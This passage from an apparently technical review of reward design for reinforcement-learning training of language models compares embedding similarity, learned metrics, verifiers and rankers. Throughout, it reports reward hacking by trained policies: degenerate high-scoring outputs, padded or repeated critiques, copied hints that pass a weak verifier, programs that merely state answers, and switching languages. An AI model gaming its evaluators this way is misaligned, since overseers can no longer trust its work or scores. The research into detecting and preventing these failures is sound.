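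BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities to judge a text, failed in all six directions. From German to English, the most frequent outputs were strings of "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. The other measures held up better. These are the changes for English to German at the point where each reward peaked:

| Measure used as the reward | Change in that measure | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Steps to the peak |
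|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | 550 |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | 400 |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | 5,750 |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | 1,950 |

COMET and UniTE, like BLEURT, learned from human ratings of translations. A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.

The BERTScore run peaked after 100 steps with a gain of less than 1%, so the policy had hardly changed, and the run is only weak evidence that BERTScore is safer than the other metrics. Either BERTScore has no universal text that scores well against any reference, or none of the 12 proposals per sentence came near one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that how they generated proposals may have affected the results. GRPO samples at random and could reach stranger texts.

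They attribute the hotel review to the data used to train both models. The English–German training corpus contained many similar reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one, and BLEURT was trained on data from the same kind of corpus. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its design, since a measure based on a language model's probabilities tends to score text higher when it is easy to generate.

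A universal text harms training only if the policy writes it. In Yang, Cheng and colleagues' GRPO experiments, using BLEURT as the reward improved translation out of English for policies that started from a general language model. In Yan, Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on BLEURT made translation from English into German and Chinese collapse, but not translation in the three directions into English.

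BLEURT reads both texts together and outputs a learned rating, so it can learn to give a high rating almost regardless of the reference. A plain cosine is limited by geometry. If two references have perpendicular embeddings, no response can have a cosine above 0.71 with both. But real embeddings point in similar directions, which loosens this limit. In the earlier example, where every embedding has a component of 0.9 in one shared direction, a text pointing exactly in that direction would have a cosine of 0.9 with everything, and would beat a genuine attempt to match the reference that scored 0.88. Such a text may not exist, but bland, generic writing is a step towards it. Pappone and colleagues counteract this by subtracting the similarity to an average text.

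PrefBERT is more vulnerable to exploitation than cosine similarity. Like BLEURT, it outputs a learned rating, so geometry does not limit how many references one response can score highly against.

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German model. One mixed the BLEURT objective with ordinary next-word training on the reference translations, and worked best with a BLEURT weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The other combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, and both combinations eliminated the repeated reviews. Under BLEURT alone, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, had dropped to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Both combinations restored it to 11.55 bits, the entropy of 3,003 different sentences.

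A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. Yan and colleagues say this applies to their whole method, which detects a defect when measures disagree and so would miss a defect that all the measures share.

### The limits of a single reference

A reference is only one of the many good answers that most open-ended prompts allow. RewardBench 2's prompt to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, has seven correct answers. If the reference is "red", then "blue" is equally correct but scores lower, and it may not even score higher than "brown", which is wrong. Similarly, if the reference essay explains opportunity cost through a factory's choice of products, a sound essay about a student choosing between a job and a degree will tend to score lower because its example is different.

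Measures of meaning tolerate rewording better than measures of word overlap do. When Yan and colleagues trained translation models against COMET or UniTE, BLEU fell for every language pair, while most other measures changed smoothly. They suggest that the models were moving towards translations with the same meaning in different words. But a response that uses a different example or line of argument from the reference does more than reword it, so its embedding should be further from the reference's.

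A small experiment with another kind of similarity gives some idea of this drawback, though no experiment covered here isolates it for embeddings. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model judge to write critiques of two responses before choosing one. Judges often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases it got right. The researchers therefore wanted to reward a critique for resembling one that a person had written about the same responses. A language model, not an encoder, listed the points in each critique and measured the overlap.

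They tested this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro measuring the overlap, recall (the share of the person's points that the judge also made) matched 46 of the labels, and precision (the share of the judge's points that the person also made) matched 39. A likely reason is that precision falls whenever the judge makes a sound point that the person left out. When they compared only the core points and ignored nitpicks, recall matched 45 labels and precision matched 44, so minor points seem to account for much of the gap. With GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three measuring models, precision on all points matched one more label than recall did.

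An error in the reference is worse than an omission. Suppose the reference essay wrongly defines opportunity cost as the combined value of all the alternatives. Essays that repeat the mistake will tend to score above essays that don't, and the policy will learn it. A ranker that overlooks the definition does less damage because it doesn't systematically favor the wrong one. A better encoder wouldn't help, since it would match the false definition more closely.

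Developers can write several references and reward the closest match:

R(y) = max over k of cos(y, reference k)

With several references, a good essay needs to resemble only one of them. But each reference costs money, and the policy can learn to copy an error in any of them. Adding references also doesn't help if the same sort of person wrote them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that their human critiques may not transfer to populations with different preferences.

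FLIP avoids the problem by using no reference answer. Essays about the factory and the student should both lead the model to guess an instruction about explaining opportunity cost. But FLIP rewards responses for fitting the prompt. Across 13 small models, it picked the best of four responses 59.6% of the time on RewardBench 2's test of staying on topic, but 27.9% on factual accuracy and 27.2% on mathematics, little better than chance. Some factual errors do change the guess. For example, if a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model may guess that the question was about China. But a wrong definition of opportunity cost probably wouldn't change the guess.

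A policy could also exploit FLIP by repeating the instruction in its response. Wang, Brahman and colleagues inserted paraphrased instructions into bad responses, and FLIP remained more accurate than the language-model judges facing similar attacks, but they did not train a policy to find the most effective insertion. In its present form, FLIP also can't reward refusals, because a response that declines a harmful request should not look like an answer to it.

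### Scoring higher by saying more

Recall was the most accurate measure in Wang, Wang and colleagues' test of 49 critiques, but it failed once they trained against it. The judge learned to produce too many criticisms, since each new one might match something the person had written and none could lower the score. The training reward rose while benchmark results got worse.

If the person made three points and the judge makes 20, including those three, recall is 1.0, but precision is 3/20, or 0.15, and F1 is 0.26. Wang, Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and gave the bonus only to critiques that scored above 0.5, so the judge could no longer get it by listing many criticisms.

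After longer training, the judge found another way to raise the score, which was to repeat the same criticism. Its responses became very long and the similarity reward rose implausibly, while the reward for choosing the right response declined. Suppose the judge makes five points and two of them match the person's three. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.67 and F1 is exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus. If it repeats one of the matching points five more times, and each repetition counts as a match, then seven of its ten points match and F1 rises to 0.68. The researchers then instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repeated arguments first. A judge might still get past that check by rewording the same criticism.

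Although a language model judged the similarity here, the same arithmetic applies to BERTScore. Its recall takes the best match for each word of the reference, so adding words to a response can hardly lower it. Precision rises if the policy repeats a word that matches well. In the earlier example, "consumers prefer imported cars and fresh bread" had an F1 of 0.74 against the reference "people like foreign cars". Adding "cars cars cars", with a match of 0.9 for each, raises precision from 0.66 to 0.73 and F1 to 0.79. In practice the repetition would also change the words' vectors, which might reduce the gain. Repetition raises precision only while the repeated word matches better than the response's average word. This is consistent with the earlier headline example, where adding "euro euro" to an almost perfect summary lowered its score.

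Yan and colleagues saw a related effect with BARTScore. When they rewarded only its recall version, which measures the probability of the reference given the translation, the model learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

A single cosine similarity has no separate recall score that a model could raise by adding text. Irrelevant additions move the average vector away from the reference, but additions on the same topic may barely move it. If the encoder truncates its input at 256 tokens, anything after that point has no effect on the score.

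F1 stops padding by penalizing every point that the reference lacks, including correct ones. A critique loses marks for a sound objection that the person who wrote the reference missed, as it does under precision. Recall doesn't penalize extra points, but it encourages padding. Comparing only core points reduces this conflict, though a person or model then has to decide which points are core.

### Is cosine similarity meaningful at all?

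Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary. They studied a simple kind of recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each item, then predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries).

Two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3, every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, and so do the system's predictions. But the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Rescaling the second entry instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8. A training objective that depends only on the predictions has the same value in all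 three cases.

Steck and colleagues proved that this happens under one common training objective. In an extreme case, they could choose a scaling that made the cosine between every two different items exactly 0. A second common objective, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, determines the cosines uniquely, but it is still unknown whether those values are useful. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the cosines between items varied greatly with the scaling. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, though their proofs cover only linear models.

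Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling an entry changes the lengths and violates that constraint. He concedes that normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

His proof doesn't account for cases where stretching one entry makes up for shrinking another. Shrunk to length 1, the two items above become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying all first entries by 1.22 and all second entries by 0.71 turns them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. With thousands of items pointing in varied directions, no rescaling is likely to preserve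 every length, so his conclusion should hold in practice.

The two sides disagree less than Bouhsine's title suggests. Steck and colleagues write that cosine similarity itself isn't the underlying cause of the problem, and the first remedy they list is to train the model on it. The developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 trained it this way, so the criticism applies only weakly to rewards that use this encoder.

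This objection applies more strongly to BERTScore, whose encoders mostly learned to predict missing words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports that cosines between BERT embeddings understate, compared with human judgments, how similar a frequent word is to other words, and even to itself in another sentence. A BERTScore reward may therefore give too little credit for matching common words. This distortion can't be very damaging in every setting, since BERTScore came second among the measures that Wang, Brahman and colleagues tried.

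Training an encoder on cosine similarity makes its cosines well defined, but not necessarily sensitive to truth. Bouhsine cites the Sentence Transformers encoders as an example of models whose cosines reflect real relationships in meaning. Yet one of these encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, did no better than chance at telling a 20% stake from a 5% one.

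## What do global scores and specialist checks each add to the other?

A global score and a specialist check can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A verifier can check the numbers that an encoder scores wrongly, and a ranker can assess the reasoning that a verifier doesn't check. This only works if the second evaluator can detect what the first one misses, and the experiments suggest that it often can't.

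### Ranking the answers that pass

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and found that its reasoning often failed to support its answer. In one example, the model derives X = −11 but gives 10 as its boxed answer. Since 10 is correct, a verifier gives the response full reward.

Their method, Groupwise Ranking Reward, starts with the verifier and discards the rollouts that fail. A language-model judge reads all the correct rollouts for a prompt together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Each correct rollout then gets

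rank reward = (b + c/2) / (K − 1) − 0.5

where K is the number of correct rollouts, b is the number in lower tiers and c is the number of others in the same tier. The rank reward lies between −0.5 and +0.5, and the method adds it to the verifier's 1. A correct rollout therefore always earns at least 0.5 and an incorrect one always earns 0.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C level, and D last:

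| Rollout | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1.00 |
| B and C | 1.0 | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Four incorrect | 0.0 | −0.89 | −1.00 |

D has the right answer, but the update does not make the policy more likely to repeat it. If more than half the group were correct, D's advantage would be negative. If all eight were correct, the ranking alone would determine the update, even if the differences between responses were trivial.

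Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards on the same data and tested each policy on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. They counted correct answers, and then counted only those whose reasoning supported the answer, according to a language model:

| Reward | Correct | Correct, with supporting reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7 |
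| Verifier only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2 |
| Verifier and a model that scores each step | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3 |
| Verifier and pointwise judge | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5 |
| Verifier and group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2 |

Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all the gain came from answers that the reasoning did not support. The stricter score peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell while ordinary accuracy held up. Adding the group ranking improved both scores.

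It is less clear that ranking explains its 2.4-point lead, about 60 questions, over the pointwise judge. Both used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pointwise judge also scored incorrect rollouts. A wrong answer with tidy reasoning could earn up to 1 point, as much as a correct answer with worthless reasoning. The lead could come from comparing responses side by side or from restricting the judge to correct ones. A run with a pointwise judge that scored only correct rollouts would help separate these explanations. Jia, Zhang and Jiang also tried three other ways of converting ranks to rewards, and the weakest of the four scored 53.2%, only 0.9 points above the pointwise judge.

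They argue that ranking gives steadier rewards. To test this, they generated eight responses to each of 500 prompts and calculated each response's reward four times. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with the pointwise judge and 0.016 with group ranking, or typical fluctuations of about 0.16 and 0.13. Some of this reduction may be built into the method. The rank reward is always 0 for an incorrect response and for the only correct response in its group, so these rewards have no variance. If the average includes them, they lower it no matter how erratic the judge is.

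The judge also received only text, so it could detect the mismatch between −11 and 10 but couldn't check whether the policy had misread a diagram.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that repair software. When two attempts both pass all the tests, the policy itself compares them and picks the one with better debugging and editing. Every 10 training steps, the study compared 200 of these verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where a coin toss between two equally common verdicts would get about 0.5. Agreement declined somewhat at later checkpoints, although the policies kept improving on the study's downstream tests. A policy that judges its own work needs no separate judge, but the standard it trains against can shift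 as its weights change.

### Keeping a similarity reward in the right language

In the Tibetan experiments, the specialist check protects the global score. Because Zhang, Liu and colleagues had trained their encoder on Tibetan–Chinese translations, replacing some of the Tibetan words in a response with Chinese ones might hardly change its similarity to the reference. To prevent this, they added a rule that looks at which script each character belongs to and returns 1 if the response is in one language and 0 if it is mixed:

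R = 1.5 · similarity reward + 1.0 · script check

The similarity reward is the cosine after the threshold and rescaling described earlier. The script check adds a bonus to a weighted sum, so it is not a hard constraint, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues call it one. A mixed-script response with a similarity reward of 0.9 gets a total of 1.35, which is higher than the 1.30 for a clean response with a similarity reward of 0.2.

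They trained Qwen3-4B on translation between Tibetan and Chinese and, separately, on writing Tibetan headlines. Each policy first had a short round of fine-tuning on examples. They compared the results with a model fine-tuned on all the data without reinforcement learning:

| Measure | After short fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Full fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
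| Translation, similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

Reinforcement learning improved on its starting point everywhere, but full fine-tuning came closer to the references on every measure. In blind comparisons, GPT-5.2 chose the fully fine-tuned model's translations more often (59.2% to 33.5%), but it chose the reinforcement-learning model's headlines more often (51.2% to 35.1%). The result for headlines may be due to the fact that many different headlines can suit one article.

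The reinforcement-learning model also retained more of its ability in Chinese. After translation training, it averaged 47.0 on a test of Chinese reading comprehension, against 41.8 for the fully fine-tuned model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues credit the semantic reward and GRPO's restrained updates. The training settings may also explain the gap, since reinforcement learning used a learning rate 40 times lower than full fine-tuning and ran for one epoch instead of three. After headline training, the two models scored nearly the same on the Chinese test.

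The evidence for the script check itself comes from four versions of the translation reward:

| Reward | Similarity after training |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and script check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and script check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that removing the script check was disastrous, but they tested this only with a reward that also contained BLEU. They did not report a run with embedding similarity alone, which is the case the argument about multilingual encoders addresses.

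The similarity score fell far below the 0.559 that the policy had before reinforcement learning. The size of this fall is also puzzling, because a policy that had learned to exploit the encoder by mixing languages should have kept a high score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that without the check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, so the check clearly mattered. But the run looks more like a general collapse than a policy that had learned to score well with bad text.

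Adding more checks didn't always help. A reward for keeping to a suitable length didn't improve the translations and lowered the Chinese comprehension score by about 2 points.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A ranker that sees only correct rollouts depends on the verifier being right. Verifiers make mistakes too, for example when a program passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small task to find out what GRPO does with such mistakes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

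The policy, Qwen2-0.5B, receives a rule such as "1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21" and six digits to convert. For 122112, the answer is 122121121221. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also includes a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error elsewhere, so the policy can pass by copying the hint.

Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight rollouts per prompt. These are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts:

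| Policy | Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The second policy earned a nearly perfect reward. All five runs showed the same pattern, as did five more that started from a different mixture of examples, in which correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

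Training raised the share of responses that the verifier accepted from 0.695 to 0.994, but it also raised the share of accepted responses that were wrong from 0.562 to 0.978. As a result, the share of all responses that were both accepted and correct fell from about 0.30 to 0.02.

GRPO gives a copied hint and a correct solution the same advantage, so whichever is more common among the accepted rollouts contributes more to the update. Copies were slightly more common at the start. Each update that favoured them put more of them in the next batch, which made the next update favour them more strongly. In simulations with a simpler policy, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. Correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell from the beginning at 0.5. Factors other than the starting share also matter, because an update that favours correct answers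 over rejected ones may happen to favour copies even more.

The task is artificial, and Moya and colleagues made the failure easy to reach by teaching the policy to copy hints in advance and using no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Their theoretical result is more general. If a verifier gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, training produces the same records in both cases. Detecting the errors then requires information that no analysis of those records can provide.

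Moya and colleagues get that information by auditing a sample of accepted answers to see whether they are correct. They estimate which change to the weights would make the discovered errors more likely, remove the part of that change that would affect overall acceptance, and update the policy in the opposite direction. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step improved more slowly but did about as well in the end (96.1% correct with a quarter audited).

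### Would a global score have caught the error?

Moya and colleagues did not try a global score on this task. Their theoretical result doesn't rule one out, since a ranker or a reference answer adds outside information, but that information would have to be relevant to the task.

A capable ranker probably could have caught the copied hints. Checking six replacements is easy for a large language model, so a judge told to look at correctness should place a true solution above a copy. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, three copies and three rejected answers, roughly the proportions at the start. If Groupwise Ranking Reward put the correct solutions in the top tier and the copies below them, the effect would be:

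| Rollouts | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1.375 | +1.39 | +0.77 |
| Three copied | 0.75 | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Three rejected | 0 | −1.15 | −1.29 |

Training would still reinforce copying somewhat, because the verifier's point outweighs the penalty for ranking low, but it would now reinforce correct solutions six times as strongly. As the policy learned to avoid rejected answers, the group's average reward would rise and the copies' advantage would turn negative.

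The ranker would need to be used from the start of training. If all prompts are equally hard, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct solution about 95% of the time when 30.5% of responses are correct, but only about 16% of the time when 2.2% are. At the lower rate, the judge would have only copies to compare in most groups, and ranking would reward whichever copy it rated highest.

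Embedding similarity looks less promising. The copied hint ends with the right digits and, on average, matches about half of the others, so an encoder might give it and the correct answer very similar embeddings. A developer who had the full correct answer as a reference could more simply compare all twelve digits exactly.

The primes and the digit task are also easy cases for a judge. When a program fails only on an unusual input, a language model reading the code may miss the error, as the tests did. If it also tends to rank neat code higher, it could place a neat but wrong program above a clumsy correct one.

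### Adding code similarity to a correctness reward

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, tested whether embedding similarity could help where a correctness check was too easy to satisfy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve school mathematics problems by writing Prolog programs, so that a person could inspect the reasoning. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and an interpreter works out what follows from them.

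The first reward ran the program and gave 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that produced no number. It also gave smaller amounts for syntax and layout. The policy often worked out the answer in English and then wrote a correct program that merely stated it, in effect "C = 10", and contained none of the reasoning.

The second reward added a term based on S, a score for the similarity between the program and a reference program. S was the average of the cosine similarity of their all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings and the share of the reference's predicate names (the names of its facts and rules) that the program also used. The added term was 2S, with a minimum of 0.5.

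Mellgren and colleagues compared the rewards under four system prompts, letting the policy make either one attempt at each of 375 problems or up to 20 attempts until a program returned a number. A program had a valid structure if it defined at least one predicate besides the final one and contained at least one arithmetic constraint. Each cell gives the percentage with the first reward, then with the second:

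| Prompt | Attempts | Accuracy | Similarity to reference | Valid structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 77.9 → 80.3 | 3.2 → 17.6 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Minimal | Up to 20 | 85.3 → 84.5 | 2.1 → 20.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Fixed layout | 1 | 85.3 → 73.6 | 5.6 → 29.1 | 1.1 → 3.2 |
| Fixed layout | Up to 20 | 89.9 → 84.5 | 8.3 → 32.0 | 1.6 → 3.2 |
| Name every constant | 1 | 34.4 → 33.1 | 31.2 → 33.3 | 49.6 → 46.4 |
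| Name every constant | Up to 20 | 66.9 → 73.6 | 59.7 → 62.1 | 94.7 → 92.5 |
| Review own reasoning | 1 | 74.4 → 79.7 | 1.6 → 4.5 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Review own reasoning | Up to 20 | 88.5 → 88.3 | 2.9 → 2.9 | 1.3 → 0.3 |

Similarity rose in seven of the eight settings, as expected, since the policy was now training on it. Accuracy rose in three and fell in five, and its average barely changed (75.3% to 74.7%). The proportion of programs with a valid structure also changed little. The policy had learned to write programs that resembled the references more closely without including the reasoning.

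The sizes of the rewards may explain some of the lost accuracy. If the reward functions are added, a correct program with a low similarity score gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for these two parts, while a program that returns the wrong number but has an S of 0.9 gets more, 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. The encoder is unlikely to correct this because it handles numbers poorly.

A more direct specialist check did change the structure. The third reward counted predicates and constraints and penalised programs that simply stated the answer. With one attempt, valid structure rose from 3.2% to 66.9% under the fixed-layout prompt and from 0% to 76.3% under the prompt that asked the model to review its own reasoning. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 7.7 points respectively. With up to 20 attempts, the gains in structure were larger and accuracy fell by less than a point. The structure check may not explain all of these gains, because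 the third reward also changed the weights on the scores during training and put the scores on a common scale.

The prompt mattered at least as much as the reward. Asking the policy to name every constant produced many valid programs even with the first reward. The minimal prompt contained a template program that just states the final answer, and with that prompt no reward raised the structure score above 0.3%.

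### How DeepSeek divided the work

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek divided the work between global scores and specialist checks in a much larger training run. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only on specialist rewards. Rules checked answers to mathematics and logic problems, test cases checked code, and a format reward made the model put its reasoning inside tags. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

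DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models in this run because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process. But the specialist rewards left some faults uncorrected. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

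For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek dealt with the mixed languages by adding another specialist reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. This is a graded version of the Tibetan script check, so reasoning with 90 out of 100 words in the right language gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 0. The added reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

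For open-ended prompts, DeepSeek added reward models. To train the helpfulness model, it used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses. These steps address the position and length biases that rankers can have, and they left about 66,000 pairs. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well.

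Most prompts therefore had one main evaluator. Mathematics problems went to the verifier and requests for general help went to a reward model, with additional checks on format and language. This avoided weighing a preference score against correctness on the same response, but it also meant the helpfulness model did not help distinguish a well-reasoned correct proof from a lucky one.

DeepSeek also limited the time spent on preference rewards, saying that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general prompts and preference rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains the order differently, saying that preference rewards became feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning skills secure. Both explanations could be true, but they lead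 to different advice. If hacking is the main danger, a developer should keep the preference stage short even when the policy already reasons well.

DeepSeek's reward formula has no embedding-similarity term. Its verifiable problems already had exact checks, and a similarity reward for open-ended prompts would have required a good reference answer for each one.

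## How should global and specialist scores be combined into one reward?

DeepSeek mostly avoided this question by giving each prompt one main evaluator. When a verifier and a global evaluator both score the same response, a developer needs a rule that turns two numbers into one. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

R = w_c · c + w_s · s

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the global score (such as similarity to a reference answer), and w_c and w_s are the weights. With weights of 1 for correctness and 2 for similarity, a wrong answer with a similarity of 0.9 gets 1.8, while a correct one with a similarity of 0.3 gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The wrong answer wins whenever

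w_s · (s_wrong − s_correct) > w_c

In this example the left side is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If similarity always lies between 0 and 1, giving it a smaller weight than correctness prevents the problem. Reward models have no fixed range, so no weight guarantees the same result. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a reward model, a wrong answer still gets a higher total reward than a correct one if the reward model scores it more than 9 points higher.

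Pappone and colleagues added their four rewards without weights. They acknowledge that rewards with different ranges can then affect the total unevenly.

### Why a weight is a poor guide to influence

Under GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies within a group, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the total. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

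They found this in translation from English to Japanese, where they added BLEURT to a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-4o-mini compared its translations with those of the starting model:

| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
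| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one translation, it wrote a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

Verifier scores and embedding similarities differ just as much in spread. In a group of four answers with two correct, the verifier scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88 have a standard deviation of 0.02. With equal weights, similarity has a correlation of about 0.04 with the advantage, so it hardly affects the update.

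### Groups that tie on correctness

The balance reverses when all the answers in a group are correct. The verifier then adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it again with the average. Only the global score is left, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight:

A = (w_s · s − w_s · mean(s)) / (w_s · std(s)) = (s − mean(s)) / std(s)

The same happens when all the answers are wrong. These are the advantages for the four cosines above, with a correctness weight of 1:

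| Group | Similarity weight | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two correct, last two wrong | 0.01 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| First two correct, last two wrong | 1 | +0.98 | +1.02 | −1.02 | −0.98 |
| All correct or all wrong | 0.01 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| All correct or all wrong | 1 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

A developer who sets the weight to 0.01 to make similarity a weak tie-breaker still gets an update as large as one from the verifier. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this weakens the effect only when the standard deviation is tiny. A constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages in the third row by about a third and leave those in the last row almost unchanged.

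Ties also become more common as the policy gets better at satisfying the verifier. If each of eight rollouts has a 50% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of groups tie. If the chance is 90%, all eight are correct in 43% of groups, and at 95%, in 66%. The global score therefore has more influence on training as the policy improves.

Whether this is harmful depends on the global evaluator. When every answer in a group is correct, a good ranker can improve the reasoning behind the answers, but an encoder may train the policy to prefer one synonym over another. When every answer is wrong, both evaluators reward the most convincing wrong answer.

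### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO gives every reward the same influence by computing a separate GRPO advantage for each one and adding the advantages together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea with adjustable weights:

A = w_c · A_c + w_s · A_s

Here A_c is the advantage from correctness alone and A_s is the advantage from the global score alone. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization then standardises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

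Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately to recover information that GRPO discards. Suppose a group has two rollouts, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one rollout passes both checks and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better rollout passes only one check. With separate normalisation, the advantages before the batch step are +2 and −2 if the better rollout passes both checks, and +1 and −1 if it passes only one.

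Liu and colleagues' method still leaves some ties. If two rollouts pass only check 1 and a third passes only check 2, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly when weighted equally, although they write that the advantages are non-zero in this case.

Separate normalisation fixes the tied-group effect if the weight is small. When all answers are correct, A_c is zero for every rollout, and a similarity weight of 0.01 limits the advantages in the example to 0.013. The batch step divides every group by the same number, so this group still has little influence compared with groups that differ in correctness.

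The drawback appears in mixed groups, where separate normalisation magnifies the small differences between cosines. These are the advantages before the batch step:

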